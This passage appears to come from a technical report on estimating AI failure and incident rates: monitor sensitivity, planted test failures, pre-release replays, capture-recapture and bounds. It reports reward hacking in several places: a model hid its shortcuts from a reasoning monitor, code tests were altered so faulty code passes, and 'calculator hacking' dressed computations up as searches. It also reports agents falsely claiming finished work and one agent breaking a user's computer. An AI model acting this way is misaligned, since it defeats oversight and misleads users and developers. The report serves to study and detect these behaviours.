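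In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judge monitored agents that carried out transactions for customers, and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting the flagged rate can't account for those defects, because the correction formula starts from the flags. For batches where the judge flagged something, the paper estimates that the true defect rate was three to six times the flagged rate, but describes this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The one-fifth sensitivity figure counts kinds of defect, while the flagged rate counts conversation turns. If the judge caught one common kind of defect and missed four rare ones, it would catch a fifth of the kinds but most of the defects.

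A weak judge makes the estimate unstable even when it flags many answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the formula's denominator, which is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. If a judge flags 30 percent of real failures and 20 percent of harmless answers, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the estimate.

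The paper also tests an alternative, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled random sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find failures in 0.28 percent of the sample. The judge flags 0.26 percent of that sample but only 0.20 percent of all conversations, so failures are probably more common in the sample than overall. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the 0.06 percentage point difference from 0.28 percent and estimates 0.22 percent. It never divides by a small number, but it needs a labelled sample that represents the conversations being measured.

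Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works if failures are more common in the new data than in the labelled sample, whereas the alternative can then be biased. But this depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. If a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, the judge will accept more of them, and the old error rates will no longer give the right correction. Developers therefore need fresh human labels for each new model, whichever method they use.

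### Planting known failures

A developer can also measure a monitor's sensitivity by adding conversations with known failures to the logs it reads and counting how many it flags. Staff secretly mark these conversations to keep them out of the real failure count. Wald proposed a similar test for aircraft, which was to fire dummy bullets at one and see where they landed.

Planting failures takes much less work than a random audit when failures are rare. If the monitor flags 145 of 200 planted failures, its estimated sensitivity is 72.5 percent, with a 95 percent range from 66 to 78 percent. The audit of 5,000 conversations gave a range of 48 to 93 percent. Planting also tests the later steps, because staff can follow a planted failure from the flag to the reviewer to the incident log.

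The range covers only chance, though, and planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. People who invent failures tend to think of clear examples. In this hypothetical case, the monitor catches 95 percent of blatant failures and half of the subtle ones:

| | Caught by the monitor | Share of planted failures | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Subtle | 50% | 10% | 50% |
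| **Overall sensitivity** | | **90.5%** | **72.5%** |

If the monitor caught 1,600 real failures, an estimate based on the planted failures would put the number it missed at about 170, when the true number was about 600.

The developer could plant copies of real failures from audits and complaints, with the details changed, and weight each type by how common it is in a random audit. This should help with types the audit has found, but it can't help with a type nobody has recognised yet, because nobody would know to plant it.

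A developer can also test whether the planted cases look real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a similar test for simulated runs of coding agents. The researchers showed a language model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, the model mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more context, such as the original code and past responses from the same tools, that rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. The same test would work for planted failures. Passing it would be encouraging, but the monitor might still notice a difference that this model missed.

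### When training changes what the monitor sees

A developer may measure a monitor's sensitivity correctly and then change it by training the model. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This reasoning often mentions when the model is earning a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

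Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to how often the reasoning contained words related to such cheating. Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. A developer that had counted only the words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

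Suppose a monitor flags every shortcut that a model mentions in its reasoning, and no others. In Google's run, its sensitivity would have fallen from 88.8 to 63.6 percent. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at both points, the monitor would flag 888 and then 636. A developer that divided 636 by the old sensitivity would estimate 716 shortcuts and wrongly report a 28 percent fall. Checking a random sample of the solutions as well as the reasoning would reveal the mistake.

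Some failures are much harder to detect without access to the model's reasoning. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) hid this reasoning from a language model that graded OpenAI's models, to see how well outsiders could do. For misaligned behaviour in general, the average error in the estimated rates rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For cases where a model concealed its uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

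### Re-running real prompts on a new model

An audit of deployment data can measure a model's failures only after its release. To estimate them earlier, OpenAI re-runs real conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
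2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model to grade the replies for known failures and to search them for new ones.
4. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The sample contains ordinary requests in their usual proportions, while most safety tests use prompts written or selected to provoke failures. Real prompts also help because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

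Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. Half of their estimated failure rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, but some errors were much larger. One failure was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

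Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Re-running GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 still gave results that differed from the real ones. If the simulation had matched the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

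The method was not clearly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, but its overall score was no better. The rates of 11 of the 20 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method was closer for 8 of these. Developers most need a forecast when rates change this much, but 11 kinds is a small sample.

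OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as Pinterest does.

Comparing the forecast with the rate counted later does not show how many failures the grader misses, because the same grader produces both figures. If it detects only half of all cases of a failure, the forecast and the later count may match at 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20 per 100,000. A developer still needs human reviewers to check a random sample of the replies that the grader passed.

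### Conversations that auditors may not read

Privacy rules limit every method that involves reading conversations. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects to the models directly. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files.

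When an audit excludes some conversations, a random sample of the rest represents only the rest. Suppose a fifth of all conversations have attachments, and a model fails in 1 percent of those but in 0.2 percent of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.36 percent, but an audit that excludes conversations with attachments would give a rate of 0.2 percent, however many conversations it covered. False figures in long documents could easily be undercounted this way. Removing names and numbers from conversations can also remove the evidence of a failure, for example when a chatbot gives one user another person's address.

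A developer could reduce the problem without giving staff access to everything by having an automated grader read the excluded conversations, where users' agreements allow it, and report only totals. Pinterest gives its labelling model the content and related data but not users' identities, restricts access to the results and deletes them after a set time. People check only a small random share of the labels. This approach exposes less private information, but the human checks are still needed to find out what the model misses.

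Outside auditors usually cannot see the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll therefore tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. When OpenAI re-ran these conversations with newer models, the estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The two factors are surprisingly close, given that the WildChat conversations are old and mostly short.

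For the failures most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors in estimates from WildChat were about 37 times as large as for other failures. This is because WildChat contains few long tasks and little tool use. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but for agents they still depend on what developers choose to measure and publish.

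## Estimating and bounding what nobody recorded

A random audit works when someone can sample from the full set of conversations, but nobody has a full set of AI incidents. Outsiders have only incomplete lists, though the overlap between two lists can help them estimate how many incidents are missing from both.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists first used this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch carries marks. For incidents, each list is like a catch, and an incident on both lists is like a marked fish caught again.

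Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 are on both. B therefore contains 15 percent of A's incidents. If B also contains 15 percent of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000:

**total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) / incidents on both = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000**

Together the lists contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are on neither. The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives (201 × 151) / 31 − 1, or 978. Allowing for chance alone, the plausible range for the total is about 700 to 1,260.

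Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition, and the analyst must match their entries correctly. If the analyst failed to recognise 10 of the 30 shared incidents, the simple estimate would rise to 1,500. The formula also assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on A is no more likely than any other to be on B.

### Why two news-based lists are not independent

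The best-known AI incident databases probably violate this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. Adding a third collection, AIAAIC, would not help much, since Richards and colleagues say it is also built mainly from news and trade media. An incident that many newspapers cover is likely to appear in all three.

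Suppose two lists of 200 and 150 incidents have 30 in common, but 20 of those appear on both lists only because the lists share news sources. Independent lists would have had only 10 in common, so the true total is (200 × 150) / 10, or 3,000. That is three times the estimate of 1,000 based on all 30 shared incidents.

Incidents that never reach the press are a bigger problem. Suppose there were 10,000 incidents, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and A and B independently picked up 20 and 15 percent of the covered ones. The lists would again have 200 and 150 entries, with 30 in common. The resulting estimate of 1,000 would be correct for incidents in the news but only a tenth of the real total. Adding more news-based lists wouldn't fix this, because they would miss the same 9,000 incidents.

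Lists can also overlap too much without sharing any source. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give the example of a cancer registry that compares death certificates with hospital records, where severe cases are more likely to appear in both. Lists that serve different places can overlap too little. For example, an English-language and a Korean-language database might share few incidents, which would make the estimate too high.

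Sun and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a range for the odds ratio. This is the odds of being on B for an incident on A, divided by the odds for an incident not on A. A ratio of 1 means independence. For two lists, their formula is

**missed by both = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / on both**

In the example, 170 incidents are only on A and 120 only on B, so the number missed is 680 times the odds ratio.

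| Odds ratio | Missed by both lists | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340 | 660 |
| 1 (independent) | 680 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| 4 | 2,720 | 3,040 |
| 10 | 6,800 | 7,120 |

An analyst who is confident that the ratio is between 1 and 4 can report a total of 1,000 to 3,040, before allowing for chance. The two lists fit every row equally well, so that confidence has to come from knowing how people compiled the lists.

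### Dividing the incidents and adding lists

If the lists overlap mainly because both favour dramatic incidents, the analyst can estimate dramatic and quiet incidents separately. In this hypothetical split, the lists are the same as before:

| | On A | On B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic incidents | 60 | 50 | 25 | 120 |
| Quiet incidents | 140 | 100 | 5 | 2,800 |
| **Sum of the two estimates** | 200 | 150 | 30 | **2,920** |
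| **One estimate for everything** | 200 | 150 | 30 | **1,000** |

The single estimate was too low because the dramatic incidents supplied 25 of the 30 matches and made both lists look more complete than they were. The separate estimates are much better if the lists are independent within each group. But the figure of 2,800 depends on only five matches, and chance alone would allow anything from about 1,200 to 8,600.

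With a third list, the analyst can measure some of the dependence between A and B. Suppose list C has 100 incidents, of which 12 are also on both A and B, 18 are on A but not B, 10 are on B but not A, and 60 are on neither. Within C, the analyst can see the incidents that A and B both missed, so the odds ratio is (12 × 60) / (18 × 10), or 4. If the same ratio applies outside C, about 3,700 incidents are on none of the three lists. The analyst can't fully check that assumption, but Sun and colleagues point to a partial test, leaving out one list at a time to see how much the estimate changes. This test would not reveal a problem if all three lists relied on the news.

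Adding a list from a different kind of source is usually better. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared the *Guardian*'s news-based list of people killed by American police in 2015 with official death records. They used only one news-based list because earlier work had found that such lists contained almost the same cases. They removed 60 *Guardian* cases that did not fit the official definition, then matched people by name and year of birth and checked the date and state of death.

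The news list and the official records had 487 deaths in common. The news list had another 599 that the official records did not classify as police killings, and the official records had 36 that the news list lacked. The formula gives 599 × 36 / 487, or about 44 deaths missing from both, for a total of 1,166. By that estimate, the news list included 93 percent of the deaths and the official records 45 percent. The official records often missed a death because the death certificate did not mention the police.

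These lists were not fully independent either, since police departments supply information to both journalists and coroners. Feldman and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the strongest dependence found in a set of earlier studies of killings in other countries, which multiplies the number of missed deaths by about 2.5. The total rose only to 1,233, because the lists shared so many cases that few could be missing. The same multiplier would double the estimate for lists A and B, from 1,000 to about 2,040, so capture–recapture is least reliable where recording is poorest.

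### Uses for AI so far

No one appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of public AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite epidemiological work on the method but do not apply it. The closest use is in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which tested whether several incomplete logs could be used to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of them.

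Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, in the main test, interrupted two logs by shutting down their relay software for 15 to 45 seconds. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and a separate ledger supplied the true count. A third record listed what the agent had left behind at the end, such as changed data and sent messages. This record was unaffected by the outage but missed about two-fifths of the actions, because the agent had later undone or overwritten them.

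| Records compared | Runs in which the 95% range contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Either log against the final state | 269 of 277 |
| One log against the other | 10 of 277 |

Comparing the two logs gave an estimate about 54 actions too low on average, because the same outage had interrupted both. Two news-based databases could fail the same way if both miss whatever journalists ignore. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly when the laptop running the test slept or was on battery. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 percent, still far better than comparing the logs.

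The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The 95 percent range then contained the true count only 19 percent of the time, and it was barely wider than before. In another test, the agent ran 86 percent of its actions through a batch command that no log itemised, and the range contained the true count in 76 percent of trials. Because the estimate doesn't reveal such gaps, developers have to check for them in the design of the logging system.

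The OECD may provide a suitable second list of public incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and open submissions. Court records could include incidents that no journalist covered, although lawsuits also attract the press. Matching incidents across lists would be harder than it is for police killings, because many AI incidents have no named victim or exact date.

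Researchers should keep an independent list of incidents separate from their own records until they have compared the two. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges aviation accident records from 128 sources, including the global compilations that could have served as independent lists. It therefore contains no estimate of the accidents that every source missed.

### When a test finds no failures

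A developer may test a system thoroughly and find no failures, but the failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5 percent when

**p = 3 / n**

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to 100 failures in 100 million uses, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

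Kolomiiets used the same reasoning to check the aviation records. Reviewers found no mistakes in 60 randomly chosen pairs of records that the software had merged automatically, but the upper limit on the error rate was still 6.0 percent, or 205 of the 3,441 merges. The formula above gives 5 percent. Kolomiiets's limit is higher because it comes from a stricter two-sided range, which leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

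The limit is too low if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts with 100 runs each, and whether the system fails depends entirely on the prompt. The developer has tested only 100 independent cases, so the limit is 3 in 100, or 3 million failures in 100 million uses. Missed failures also raise the limit. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, it doubles to 6 in 10,000. If users ask for riskier things than the testers did, the calculation gives no upper limit for real use.

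### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Recording only whether each prompt led to a failure wastes information. Two prompts may both get a harmless answer, although one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful one and the other 1 in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They used the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment:

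1. Draw 100 to 1,000 prompts from the same distribution as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
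5. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as the riskiest 1 in 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In this hypothetical example, the riskiest prompt's chance of a harmful answer rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ as the number of prompts grows from 100 to 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

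| Prompts | Riskiest prompt's chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to expect a 1 in 60 risk.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for Claude models, then compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the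 scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, but they make a single forecast a poor basis for a release decision.

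Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information worded differently. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for keywords. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, and a model's answers may not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

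All the forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts, and forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

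Later papers develop the approach but do not remove this limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested forecasts on 7,725 harmful requests, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. It estimated risk on a random 30 percent and successfully forecast the worst cases in the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large and probably contained paraphrases of the same requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a change in prompts, whether from attackers or by accident, can make rare failures much more common.

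*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train agents so that the method of Jones and colleagues can forecast their worst failures more accurately. The paper also notes that importance sampling, a rival method that concentrates on cases likely to fail, can be accurate but causes many failures during testing. Those failures may be dangerous if the agent can do real damage.

### Bounds when the reporting probability is unknown

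Often an analyst has one list, no second source and no access to the model. The counts still limit what can be true. Suppose users report 300 deleted files and 60 false figures, and the analyst believes only that people report between 1 and 50 percent of each kind of failure. Dividing the counts by these percentages gives the possible totals:

| | Reports | If people report 50% | If people report 1% |
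|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 300 | 600 | 30,000 |
| False figures | 60 | 120 | 6,000 |

The ranges overlap, so either failure could be more common. There are five times as many reports of deleted files as of false figures, so false figures are more common if users are more than five times as likely to report a deleted file as a false figure.

This reversal threshold is often more useful than the ranges, because the analyst needs to judge only one ratio. Here a factor of five is plausible, because false figures are much harder to notice (the gap in the earlier worked example was 25). If both failures had been equally easy to notice, a fivefold gap would have been implausible, and the ranking by reports would probably have been right.

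The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, the approach behind Wald's bounds on later hits, into a general method for problems like this. The analyst first assumes nothing about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time. Suppose a developer starts 1,000 agent runs and has logs for 800, of which 40 failed. The other 200 could all have succeeded or all have failed.

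| Assumption about the 200 missing runs | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 24% |
| They failed at least as often as the logged runs | 5% to 24% |
| They failed one to four times as often as the logged runs | 5% to 8% |

Without assumptions, the range is as wide as the share of missing runs, 20 percentage points. Nearly all the narrowing comes from assuming that missing runs failed at most four times as often as recorded ones, so critics know which assumption to question.

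*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to find out whether failures cause harm more often in highly automated systems, where people have less chance to intervene. The paper notes that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, but it does not calculate them.

A simple example gives an idea of the result. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, 80 of them from highly automated systems:

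| Share of incidents unreported | Possible share from highly automated systems |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64% to 84% |
| 50% | 40% to 90% |
| 90% | 8% to 98% |

If more than 37.5 percent of incidents go unreported, the database cannot establish that most incidents involve highly automated systems. The unreported share is probably much higher, so Manski's bounds will be too wide to be of much use without further assumptions about which incidents people report.

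Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an association. If harm appears three times as common in highly automated systems, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. A hidden factor, such as a company's appetite for risk, would have to raise both the chance of high automation and the chance of harm by a factor of at least 5.4. But selective reporting could account for the whole difference if harm from highly automated systems were only three times as likely to be reported as harm from other systems. For an incident database, the analyst should therefore compare the plausible gap in reporting with 3, not 5.4.

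Their case study has a selection problem of its own. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from the loss and infer a 98 percent chance of failure per release. But they chose the case because the release failed. Estimating how often such releases fail would also require a count of the ones that went well, and they list such counts among the data that future studies need.

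### Deciding with a range

A range is more useful than abstaining when a decision can't wait. Suppose the developer has time to fix either deleted files or false figures this month, and one failure of each kind does equal harm. For each choice, it can work out how many more failures it might have prevented by choosing the other:

| Fix first | Worst case for this choice | Extra failures that the other fix would have prevented |
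|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 600 deleted files, 6,000 false figures | 5,400 |
| False figures | 30,000 deleted files, 120 false figures | 29,880 |

Fixing deleted files first limits the possible mistake. But if one false figure does as much harm as ten deleted files, as it might in a medical report, the developer should fix false figures first, because the worst cases become 59,400 and 28,800 in units of deleted files.

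This rule uses only the extremes, so better information about reporting can change its result. Suppose the developer traces how each failure reaches the data and concludes that users report 30 to 60 percent of deleted files but only 1 to 5 percent of false figures. Then there were at most 1,000 deleted files and at least 1,200 false figures. The ranges are still wide, but they no longer overlap, so false figures were more common.

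When the range leaves the decision open, the developer has to choose what to measure next. If an estimate comes from multiplying or dividing several uncertain numbers, a good first step is to divide the top of each number's range by the bottom. Here is a hypothetical estimate of the yearly damage from the 60 reported false figures:

| Unknown | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting probability | 1% to 50% | 50 |
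| Damage per false figure | $10 to $100 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 80% to 100% | 1.25 |
| **Total damage** | **$960 to $600,000** | **625** |

Re-reading the 60 reports would take little effort, but it could reduce the overall factor only from 625 to 500. An exact figure for the damage would reduce it to about 63. Even a rough random audit would help more than that. If it narrowed the reporting probability to a threefold range, such as 2 to 6 percent, the factor would fall to about 38.

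Whether a measurement is worth paying for depends on the price of the fix. If the fix costs $500, the developer should make it immediately, because the damage is at least $960. If it costs $50,000, the damage could be far smaller or far larger than that, and a $5,000 audit might prevent an expensive mistake.

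## Collecting data that lose fewer failures

An audit can fill some of the gaps in old data, but preventing gaps usually takes less work. For example, a developer that records when each failure happened won't have to estimate the date later.

### What a report should record

Most of the corrections in earlier sections depend on facts that incident reports often leave out. Six fields supply most of them:

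| Field | What to enter | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | When the failure happened, or the earliest and latest possible dates | Sorting failures by when they happened, and correcting for late reports |
| Discovery date | When someone first recognised the failure | Separating slow detection from slow reporting |
| How it was found | Complaint, monitor, audit, search of old logs, outsider or press | Comparing like with like, and estimating a total from overlapping lists |
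| Exposure | Uses in which this failure could have occurred, for each version of the system | Turning a count into a rate |
| Search effort | Number of records searched, their dates and the search method | Calculating failures per record searched |
| Random sample | Whether the case came from one, and its chance of selection | Estimating how many failures nobody reported |

Exposure and search effort are measured over a period, rather than for each failure. If people fill in the form only after a failure, nobody will record a month in which a team searched a million logs and found nothing. The developer should therefore enter both figures every month, even if the team found no failures.

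Suppose a developer receives 30 reports in the first quarter that its agent exceeded its permissions, all of them user complaints about that quarter. In the second quarter it receives 90, of which 50 are complaints about that quarter and 40 come from a search of first-quarter logs. The agent made 100,000 runs in the first quarter and 200,000 in the second, and reviewers audited 5,000 random runs from each.

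| Method of counting | Field it requires | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, by date received | None | 30 | 90 |
| Reports, by date of failure | Event date | 70 | 50 |
| Complaints only, by date of failure | How it was found | 30 | 50 |
| Complaints per 1,000 runs | Exposure | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Failures per 1,000 runs, from the audit | Random sample | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The agent looks safer in the second row only because nobody searched the second quarter's logs, and the search-effort field would show that. The audit implies about 200 failures in the first quarter and 480 in the second, so users complained about roughly 15 percent of the failures in the first quarter and 10 percent in the second. But the reviewers found only 10 failures in one sample and 12 in the other, so chance could easily explain the difference. Although the number of reports tripled, the developer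 has no good evidence that the failure rate changed.

Some failures have no clear date. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the end of the harm is also hard to date because many of the children went into foster care. Incident forms should therefore accept an earliest and a latest date, so that reporters don't have to invent a single one and analysts can test whether a trend depends on the choice. The same case could count as one incident or as thousands, so forms should also have a field for the number of people or uses a report covers.

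The six fields help with counting failures but not with explaining them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. It mentions an agent that changed a user's computer until it no longer worked. An investigator would have to read the log to find out whether the user's request was vague, a tool hid an error message or the model ignored a warning. Public databases rarely have such material, partly because it is sensitive. A report should therefore identify the relevant log, and filing the report should stop its automatic deletion.

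### Required, voluntary, confidential and automatic

The fields are useful only if somebody files a report or software creates a record. Each way of collecting failures loses different ones:

| Method | What it captures well | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports | Severe events that a company would rather hide | Events below the threshold, or that the company never noticed |
| Voluntary reports | Odd problems that no rule anticipated | Failures that nobody has a reason to mention |
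| Confidential reports | People's own mistakes and near misses | Details that would help analysts match or follow up a case |
| Automatic recording | Every event that the software recognises, with exposure | Causes, and failures that look normal to the software |

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They distinguish systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold someone responsible, and suggest keeping the two separate. Few systems do both well, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information.

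American aviation took this approach after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a national reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports instead. NASA removes names before adding a report to a public database. The FAA can still act on a violation it discovers by other means, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event within ten days and the violation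 was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

This arrangement brings in near misses that would otherwise go unrecorded, but it probably over-represents mistakes that might lead to a penalty, because pilots have an extra reason to report them. The public database also gives only the month of each event, which makes it harder to match reports with other records. An AI reporting body could avoid part of this difficulty by matching cases across lists before removing identifying details.

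In flight-data programmes, airlines copy data from ordinary flights and use software to search it for events such as an approach to landing that was too fast or too steep. This finds events even when the crew did not notice them or would not report them, and the airline knows how many approaches its aircraft made. However, the data may show that an approach was too fast without showing that a controller had asked the crew to keep its speed up. Airlines therefore often let one trusted person, usually from the pilots' union, identify the crew and ask what happened.

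AI developers already have something like flight data in their logs, but fewer have an equivalent of NASA's programme. A log will not show that a manager skipped a safety test or told staff not to investigate a complaint. An employee could report either to an outside body if the employer could not find out who reported it.

Voluntary reporting can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, while the median study of drug side effects found that people reported only 6 percent. A bird strike usually leaves physical evidence, and nobody has to admit a mistake to report it. Several groups can also report the same strike; air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of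 workers, such as pilots, dispatchers and mechanics. An AI system could likewise have separate forms for users, for businesses that deploy it and for people it harms who never used it. But even a perfect form would leave reporting of false figures and flattery far below 91 percent, because most users don't notice these failures.

### What reports on medical devices leave out

American law has long required manufacturers of medical devices to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

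In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 108 events (25 percent) might be related to the AI. Another 148 reports (34 percent) did not contain enough information to tell. If all 108 events were related, the true share could be anywhere from 25 to 60 percent. If some were not, it could be lower. More reports of the same kind would not narrow this range much, because many would also leave out what the software did.

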